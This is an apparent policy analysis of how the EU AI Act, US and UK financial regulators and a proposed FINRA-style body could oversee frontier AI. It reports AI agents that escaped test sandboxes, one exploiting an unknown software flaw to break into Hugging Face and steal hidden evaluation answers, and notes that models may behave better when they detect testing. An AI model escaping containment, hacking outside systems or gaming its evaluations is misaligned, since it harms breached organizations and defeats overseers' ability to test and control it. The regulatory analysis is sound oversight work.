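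The Californian company in the earlier example, whose chatbot model could write working attacks on software, would have to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will. For a planned training run, the deadline could fall before the model exists. The company can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.

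The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It considers factors such as the size of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. An annex to the Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask for reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

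### What the Commission can do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, and most must also document how they trained and tested it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

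If the Commission doubted that the Californian company had tested its model properly, it would probably start with an information request under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that the Act requires the company to keep, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. In the request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before the request is sent, the AI Office can question the company informally in a "structured dialogue".

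Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so if the company's documents are not enough to determine whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. It can also demand access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

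That wording seems broad enough to cover the grey-box and white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe. But the article doesn't mention weights, raw reasoning or helpful-only versions, so a company could dispute whether a particular kind of access is "appropriate". The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules for evaluations, and those rules could determine how much access its testers get.

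Before the Commission had these powers, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web. IAPP, a privacy association, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider facing a possible recall would have good reason to offer commitments during a structured dialogue, because the Commission can make suitable commitments binding and close the matter.

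The Act defines recall only for AI systems, where it means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a hosted model, this would presumably mean cutting off European customers. The company could still sell the model in America, because the Commission's power concerns the European market.

The article's general power to request compliance also, oddly, covers Articles 53 and 54, which apply to all general-purpose models, but not Article 55. If the Californian company failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could fine it but could not use this power to request that it comply with Article 55. It's unclear whether legislators intended this or made a drafting error.

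Article 93 calls these measures requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, about eleven days' revenue. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

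Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, a fast-growing company can face a fairly small fine. If the same provider's turnover then tripled to €60 billion, a €600 million fine would be 1% of its current revenue. A developer might be willing to pay that much to keep a profitable model on sale in Europe, though it would risk further fines by continuing to refuse.

The Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if the company hasn't released a dangerous model, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who spoke to The Next Web. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Political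 pressure may also restrain the Commission. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

### What outsiders can examine and publish

An independent safety researcher cannot use any of the Commission's powers. The nearest route is through the Act's scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects for their technical expertise and independence from AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the test for systemic risk. An alert can prompt the Commission to designate or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. The Commission decides whether to act on these alerts and requests.

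The experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same standards of expertise and independence. They might see much more of a model than any customer does. But Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Recital 167 extends this protection to public and national security interests, legal proceedings and classified information. An appointed expert who found a serious flaw would report it to the Commission and usually need the Commission's agreement to publish anything about it.

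Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. Anyone in the EU can request Commission documents under a separate transparency law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an ongoing investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. The public might therefore learn that the Commission had restricted a model without seeing the tests that led to the decision.

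The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives researchers more than the Act does. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

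A signatory can skip the external evaluation that the code requires before release if the model is about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or if the signatory searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that finds no evaluator must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

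The terms for testing after release are more generous. Signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to its raw reasoning where available. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. This access would meet several of the needs Charnock and colleagues identify. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but the code doesn't define an adequate number.

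The code also contains the kind of safe harbour that Longpre and Appel, among others, have called for. A signatory promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. A company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

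These are better terms than Anthropic's outside testers had in 2025, when the company could redact their findings. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, and a researcher it turns down seems to have only an ordinary account, subject to its terms of service. Signatories' full safety reports go to the AI Office, and the code also asks signatories to publish summaries, with sensitive details removed, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

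### The first inquiries

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first occasion to use the new powers. One was the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, were responsible. While taking an evaluation, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the hidden answers.

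In the other incident, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. By 31 July the Commission was talking to both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal information requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, as well as external evaluation and how companies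 monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organizations. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. So far, then, the Commission has used the mildest of its compulsory powers, the request for information.

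#### Does the research exemption apply?

The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still in research, development or prototyping. Together, these provisions support an argument that both incidents fall outside the Commission's authority because they happened during tests.

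The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". MLex reported in September that lawyers and legislators were unsure how this exception applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained environment. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. That definition makes the exception harder to apply to the hack of Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't trying to test anything on the company's servers.

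The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another approach, treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's text gives this some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, and Article 92 expressly allows the AI Office to ask about internal testing and safeguards in a structured dialogue. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold can also arise before release. These provisions would make less sense if the Commission had no authority over anything before release. A company could reply that they apply only to models it eventually releases.

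Much therefore depends on whether each model was already on the market when it escaped. If it was, the exclusion for testing *before* release is a poor fit. A company could still say that the agent was a research prototype built on the released model, but the released model's risk assessment should arguably have covered its use in such tests.

It is less clear whether the rules apply to a model that a company keeps entirely in-house. The European Commission says they can apply if the model is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Under that reading, the rules might cover a model that writes much of the code for a company's chatbot, but probably not one that had only ever been tested, even if it could break into other companies' systems. The critics who want legislators to amend the exemption have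 the stronger argument in that second case.

#### Was either breach a "serious incident"?

If the Act does apply, a provider has to report serious incidents, but it is debatable whether these breaches count. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't list unauthorized access to a computer.

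The Commission could argue that a breach exposed Europeans' personal data and so infringed their fundamental rights, or that it seriously harmed the victim's property. Either argument would depend on what the agents accessed and copied. The Commission's reported question about EU-based victims may be relevant here. If an agent broke in, took some test answers and damaged nothing, a company could reasonably argue that the Act did not require it to report the breach.

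The code of practice is clearer. Its timetable for incident reports covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks, and gives a signatory five days to send a first report after learning of its model's involvement. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. OpenAI and Anthropic are bound by that timetable as signatories, but breaking a promise in the code doesn't automatically break the law. The Commission would still have to show that the company failed in a duty under the Act itself, using the lapse as evidence.

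California's SB 53 has a similar gap, and nobody had to report the Hugging Face breach under it. Legislators in both places listed the kinds of damage they feared, but an agent can escape its developer's control without causing any of them. Requiring reports of the escape itself would give regulators earlier warning. The rule would need a minimum threshold for seriousness, since agents may depart from their instructions in trivial ways every day.

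### Military and national-security uses

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24 justifies it partly by citing the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. Suppose the Californian company sells its chatbot to the public and also builds a separate system for an intelligence agency, which uses it only to find flaws in foreign networks. The intelligence system is outside the Act, but the company keeps all its duties under the Act for the public chatbot, even if some soldiers also use it. Under the same recital, a military system falls within the Act if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or ordinary policing.

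The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, while the systemic-risk duties apply to the *models* inside them. This difference helps the Commission when a company supplies the same model to everyone, because the model is still on the civilian market. If a company built a model solely for armed forces, the wording would leave some doubt about whether the duties apply, but the Commission would be unlikely to get to examine the model.

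National security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A system that looks for weaknesses in a country's power grid could serve either purpose, and an agency that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to classify it as national security. An article on Verfassungsblog, an academic law blog, warns that the unclear boundary could create legal uncertainty and that a future court ruling might narrow the exclusion.

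Moving a system into the excluded category would remove every tool described above. The developer would no longer have to report incidents involving the system to the AI Office, and the Commission could not demand its test results, send in experts, request a recall or impose a fine. The code's promises to outside evaluators would also be of little use, since they help developers comply with duties that would no longer apply.

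A foreign government would not have this effect just by treating a model as a security matter. If the US government classified its tests of the Californian company's model, the company would still have to meet its European duties for as long as it sold the model in Europe, and might have to tell the Commission that American law forbade it to share some results. But if the US government kept the model off the European market, the main condition for those duties would not be met. The Commission would then probably have to ask for access to examine the model, as it did for months with Mythos.

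## Claude Mythos and the banks: AI as a risk to financial stability

On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. In the company's tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Banks run much of the same software, so a criminal with a model like this could attack many of them at once.

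On the same day, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations supervised access to Mythos to find and repair such flaws. The partners included one bank, JPMorgan Chase, along with the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and large technology companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article in Notice & Comment by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended the briefing, but JPMorgan's chief executive could not.

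Shah writes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve didn't answer reporters' questions about it, so their reasons are unknown. Shah suggests that officials in general may avoid written records because courts can order their disclosure and because a record may set a precedent that limits what officials can do next time. A briefing is neither a rule nor an order, so the usual requirements to publish those did not apply.

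The lack of a record could cause legal trouble for the banks. Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty to respond to serious warning signs. If one of the five banks suffered a major breach, its shareholders could argue that the briefing was such a sign, and neither side would have an official account of what the chief executive heard. Shah proposes that regulators give attendees a written summary, which each bank would pass to its board's risk committee. The summary would stay confidential under the bank examination privilege, which protects communications between banks and their supervisors. It would help the banks and their lawyers, but the public would learn no more than it did in April.

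Bessent and Powell could summon the bank chiefs because banks depend on federal regulators for permission to operate. Bank supervisors had no comparable authority over Anthropic. They could tell Citigroup to repair its software faster but had no obvious legal power to make Anthropic admit the bank to Glasswing.

### How supervisors test a bank

Financial regulators pay special attention to firms whose failure could bring down others. American banks with at least $100 billion in assets automatically come under stricter federal rules, but a firm that isn't a bank comes under them only if officials designate it as *systemically important*.

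The largest banks have resident examiners, government employees who work at the bank for much of the year. They can read internal documents, question staff and require the bank to fix what they find. AI companies have no equivalent. The only outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI's offices. But bank examination is getting narrower. In August 2026, two of the three main federal bank regulators told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners may find it harder to press a bank about a software weakness that hasn't yet cost it money.

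*Capital rules* limit how much of its business a bank can fund with borrowed money. Capital is roughly what shareholders have invested plus the profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, weighted by risk, so that a business loan counts for more than a government bond.

A *stress test* estimates whether that capital would last through a bad recession. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $130 billion of capital, a ratio of 13%. That is close to the American average of about 13.5% reported in FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026). In the regulator's scenario, unemployment doubles and property prices collapse. The bank loses $70 billion on loans and $20 billion on trading, but earns $30 billion from its ordinary business. Its capital falls from $130 billion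 to $70 billion, or 7% of its risk-weighted assets if those stay the same size. The basic minimum is 4.5%, so the bank survives. A bank that started at 10% and suffered the same losses would end at 4%, below the minimum.

The Federal Reserve uses the result to set each bank's capital requirement. Apart from dividends and some extra charges, the requirement is the 4.5% minimum plus the fall in the ratio, so a fall of 6 percentage points makes it 10.5%. A bank below its requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

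In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If the same scenario had produced a fall of 4 points the year before, the average fall would be 5 points and the requirement 9.5%. The bank with 10% would then meet its requirement, even though the latest test had shown it falling below the minimum. Averaging gives banks steadier requirements but makes the test slower to respond to new dangers, which would be a serious drawback in a test for AI.

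### What an AI developer could hold instead of capital

A regulator could require an AI developer to hold enough money to pay for damage its models cause. That would reduce the risk that the developer goes bankrupt before paying its victims. But it would not make the developer less likely to lose control of a model, in the way that holding more capital makes a bank less likely to fail.

For a model like Mythos, a closer equivalent of capital might be time. If the model found 1,000 serious flaws in software that banks use, and engineers could repair 50 a week, they would need 20 weeks, and they would have to finish before criminals got a similar model. Research by Britain's AISI, cited by UK Finance (2026), a trade association, suggests that models with published weights may be only four to eight months behind the frontier. The engineers would finish 15 weeks early if they had eight months,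 or about 35 weeks, but would still have 150 flaws to repair if they had only four months, or about 17 weeks.

The real repair effort is harder to plan. UK Finance reported that by July 2026 Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them. Some of the rest may turn out to be harmless, but someone still has to check them, then write and install any repairs, and hurried changes can cause outages.

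This test also has a weakness that a capital test doesn't, because the number of unrepaired flaws is a poor measure of the likely loss. One flaw in a payment system could be enough for a serious attack, while a hundred in less important software might do little harm. By contrast, a bank that misses its capital minimum by one dollar is almost exactly as safe as a bank that just meets it.

It also mostly measures how quickly other companies can repair their software. A test of the developer might assume that an AI agent escapes, then compare how long staff need to notice and stop it with how long the agent needs to do serious damage. A supervisor could run this as an exercise. Turning the result into a legal minimum would be harder, because there have been too few escapes to estimate either time with confidence, whereas regulators can use data from decades of recessions to estimate loan losses.

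### Why the American powers stop at finance

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate nonbank companies for Federal Reserve supervision. The council, a panel of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a company if the company's financial distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. A designated company may face capital rules and stress tests.

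The Act applies that test only to nonbank *financial* companies, which must generally get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or have 85% of their assets in them. A company that earns its money by selling access to AI models doesn't qualify, even if banks depend on it and its models could disrupt every one of them, so Congress would have to change the definition before the test could apply.

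FSOC has rarely used this power, even on companies that do qualify. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) lists the only four companies FSOC has designated under it, all in 2013 and 2014: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and the council later released the other three.

On 25 March 2026, two weeks before the Mythos briefing, the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make designation rarer still. It would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, and would then have to weigh costs against benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. A company under review would normally have 180 days to fix the problem. The threat would also have to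 be able to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who presented the plan, acknowledged that this set the bar "very high", according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

Asset managers and insurers welcomed a change that would make Federal Reserve supervision of such companies "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). The council had not adopted the guidance by 15 July, when members heard a summary of public comments and planned to keep working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Treasury's account of the next meeting, on 29 September, relayed in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), does not mention the guidance.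 The looser 2023 guidance stays in force until the council replaces it.

The proposed focus on activities might suit AI better than designation does. If most banks used the same model to approve loans, the council could treat that as a shared risk and ask bank regulators to set limits. The proposal still lists concentration and cybersecurity weaknesses as things that can make the financial system fragile. But the council's recommendations to other regulators are not binding, and those regulators would still have to act through the banks.

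The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, such as bookkeeping and data processing. If an AI company did that work under contract, regulators could examine the service. But the law gives them no clear way to examine a model that the company hasn't sold to a bank, and Mythos was dangerous to banks whether or not they were the developer's customers.

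The council also watches AI because companies that build data centres are taking on more debt. Staff discussed this debt at the March meeting, and a committee recommended monitoring it. If AI companies earned less than investors expected, lenders could lose money even if every model worked safely. Bank stress tests could assess this risk well because the loss would be an ordinary financial one.

### Britain's power over suppliers

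Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a *Critical Third Party*, even if the supplier is not itself a financial company. The Treasury can do this if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them.

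The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then share oversight. They can make rules for the supplier, demand information, commission a report from an outside expert, investigate suspected breaches and, with a warrant, enter its premises. They can also direct it to do or stop doing anything, if this would advance their objectives. A supplier that follows a direction meant to protect the financial system generally can't be sued for damages for doing so. It can challenge the direction before a tribunal.

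The harshest penalty is a ban on supplying financial firms, but the regulators may impose one only if they are satisfied that it won't threaten financial stability. That is hardest to show for the suppliers banks depend on most, so the ban is least usable against them. The regulators could still attach conditions to the service or publicly criticize the supplier.

Suppose most British banks used one company's AI agents to process payments. The Treasury could designate the company, and the regulators could require it to show how it would restore the service after an outage. They could perhaps also order tests of the model itself, since their power to give directions is broadly worded. However, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services supplied to financial firms. Testing whether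 the model could help someone build a weapon would go well beyond that.

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Its chair, Meg Hillier, complained in April that the powers were "sitting unused" (Andy Bruce, Reuters). The first designations took effect on 13 July and covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The nine designated firms did not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

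The cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so the regulators may gain some insight into how banks use those models. But according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services the companies provide to the financial sector.

Designating Anthropic would have done little about Mythos, because the law addresses the risk that a supplier's service will fail. The fear in April was that a model would be extremely effective at helping someone attack a bank, and the attacker might have got that model from a company with no financial customers.

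#### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

The Treasury Committee also asked for AI-specific stress tests. In reply, the Bank of England's deputy governor described scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The scenarios are meant to inform the Bank's wider stress tests, and Breeden did not promise a separate AI test that banks could pass or fail.

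The Bank is also simulating markets in which AI agents trade. If many agents learn similar strategies, they might all sell at once and deepen a crash. This is called *herding*, and testing only one agent would not reveal it. The researchers may also study whether changing the agents' goals would reduce herding.

Mythos made cyberattacks more prominent in this work. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that advances in AI, and unequal access to it, had increased the risks from cyberattacks and outages. According to UK Finance, AISI had by then seen frontier models complete multi-stage attacks with little human help, but its tests did not show that the models could reliably break into well-defended systems. The Bank was considering AI scenarios for its existing cyber tests, in which hired testers attack a firm's systems as a real intruder would. It also said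 that a shared service might shut down as a precaution and disrupt many firms. The American export order against Anthropic that June had shown how suddenly a model could become unavailable.

In the meantime, the duties fall on financial firms. In a joint statement, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury told firms to find and repair vulnerabilities faster and to manage risks from their suppliers, but gave no instructions to AI developers.

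### What researchers can see

The Federal Reserve publishes the scenarios for its bank stress tests and each bank's results, so outside economists can ask whether the assumed recession was severe enough. Under the September reforms, it will also invite comments on its scenarios and models every year. A researcher could then propose a scenario in which an AI-assisted attack stops payments at several banks.

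American regulators treat examination reports, ratings and related correspondence as *confidential supervisory information*, which belongs to the regulator even when the bank holds a copy. The bank generally can't publish it without permission, and freedom of information law exempts it from disclosure. If examiners reviewed how JPMorgan used Mythos and found a serious problem, JPMorgan would generally need the regulator's permission to send their report to a safety researcher. British law also restricts what financial regulators may disclose about the firms they oversee.

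This secrecy has practical purposes. Banks may be more candid with examiners if their admissions stay private, and news of a weakness could start a run on a bank or show an attacker where to strike. But the secrecy seriously hinders AI research. A flaw that examiners found in one bank's use of a model might also affect hospitals and power companies using the same model, and they would have no access to the findings.

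The Critical Third Parties regime produces some public information. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that designation orders are public and that regulators can publish a statement when a supplier breaks the rules. The outside experts who write reports for the regulators are a kind of external auditor, usually paid by the supplier. An independent safety researcher has no right to take part, see such a report or make the regulators commission one.

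So far, financial authorities have relied on tests that outside organisations run and are free to publish. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* cites AISI's published evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI isn't a financial regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal power to access models among the gaps in British law (*Guardrails for growth* (2026)). If a developer stopped cooperating, the Bank would lose some of its best evidence, and outsiders would no longer have published evaluations to read.

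### Risks that build up across developers

Before 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was safe on its own. But many banks had bought similar mortgage investments, and when prices fell they all lost money at once. *Macro-prudential* regulators look for these shared weaknesses across the whole financial system.

AI developers might have them too. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of a serious security breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least three developers have one in the same year is about 1 in 13,000. But if the whole 2% comes from a flaw in monitoring software that all five use, that chance rises to 1 in 50. An inspector who visited each company separately would report a 2% risk in either case and might miss the difference.

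*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a warning system for this problem that borrows from Dodd-Frank and Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the crisis. It focuses on models that developers use internally, where product law is of little use and the reach of the EU AI Act is disputed. In one part of the system, developers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to groups of specialists who could act on it.

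The other part would tighten safeguards automatically as a developer's models became more capable, much as a bank needs more capital when it takes on riskier assets. It relies on three measures: "effective compute-at-risk", the cumulative hours that testers have spent attacking a model, and a score for how robust its alignment is. The advantage of fixing the response in advance is that a regulator wouldn't have to win an argument with a developer in the middle of a race to release a model.

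The measures are the weakest part of the proposal. Capital can absorb any kind of loss, but a regulator learns nothing about biological weapons from an hour of testing for cyberattacks. Testing hours also measure effort rather than thoroughness, so a developer could reach a required total with inexperienced testers or with testers who kept repeating failed attacks. The alignment score would be more informative if it were accurate, but a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Measures based on compute have the faults that legislators have already struggled with.

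Bank regulators sometimes choose the wrong scenario, even with much better data than AI regulators would have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario that year assumed falling interest rates, and the bank was not yet subject to the test. A regulator choosing scenarios for AI would also have far less experience to draw on.

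Publishing the scenarios would let independent researchers notice such gaps, but it would also make the test easier to game. Banks can rearrange their investments to suit a test they know in advance, and a developer could train a model on the published questions. A regulator could publish the general scenarios and past results while keeping the exact questions secret until the test is over.

Regulators would also have less authority over AI developers than they have over banks. A bank that ignores its supervisor can ultimately lose its licence and its deposit insurance. American AI developers need neither, so regulators would have no equivalent penalty unless Congress created one. Automatic safeguards would therefore require either legislation or an agreement that developers could leave. The proposed AI regulator modelled on Wall Street's FINRA has the same problem.

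The clearinghouse could start sooner, because it needs neither a substitute for capital nor a minimum score. Developers could begin by reporting escapes and stolen weights under a voluntary agreement. They would probably insist on confidentiality, so researchers might not see individual reports. But if the clearinghouse published yearly counts of each type of incident, researchers could at least tell whether the same failure was happening at several companies.

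## The White House accord and the proposed FINRA for AI: rules borrowed from finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, writes and enforces many of the rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA charges fees to the firms it regulates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can rewrite them.

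FINRA's examiners visit a brokerage, read its records and tell it to correct any problems they find. For a serious breach, FINRA can bring the firm before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, so brokers take the rules seriously even though a private body writes them.

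Lawyers call this kind of body a *self-regulatory organization*. Congress has also used the model for futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing. In 2026, several people proposed one for frontier AI.

### The proposals

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces the idea to his own April proposal. Google adopted the structure in a June white paper and called the body a "FARO". *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says the plan would have developers submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

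Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July and said he wanted the body working by the end of the year. He suggested that independent technical experts sit on its board, that the industry pay for it, and that it develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's version of the report, the plan was meant to please banks worried about cyberattacks as well as AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. It was still unclear who would fund the regulator, which tests it would run and what the SEC would do.

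### How Thomas's version would work

Under Thomas's proposal, any organization with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, would have to join. The supervising agency would update this figure and eventually replace it with a capability test. Thomas doesn't want members to control the threshold, because established companies could set it to suit themselves. The agency could also designate a company as covered if it had plainly arranged its affairs to avoid the rules. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them.

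The body's money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would make it harder for any one developer to threaten the budget. For example, a 0.1% charge on $200 billion in annual billings would raise $200 million a year. Thomas expects a good AI engineer to cost about $1 million a year, so 100 of them would use up half the budget.

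Suppose the Californian company from the earlier example trains a new model above the threshold. The model would have to pass a set of safety tests before the company could use it, even internally. Examiners would also audit how the company selected data, trained the model and monitored it after release. If they thought the monitoring was too weak, they would first try to agree on improvements with the company. If that failed, the body could hold a formal hearing and order extra tests or closer monitoring. The company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

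The agency would concentrate on the worst violations, for which it could suspend a released model or impose a large fine. One reason to give the agency its own enforcement powers is constitutional, since courts do not let a private body exercise government power without supervision. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision.

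Thomas and Bessent disagree about which agency should supervise. The SEC has long experience overseeing bodies like FINRA, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build a new supervisor in the Commerce Department from part of CAISI.

Most of this requires an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that didn't meet the agreed standards.

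### Would the industry control its own regulator?

Critics worry about *capture*, in which the body would come to serve the companies it regulates. Nguyen and colleagues think the closest parallel is credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 crisis collected fees from the issuers of the investments they rated. An issuer that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency.

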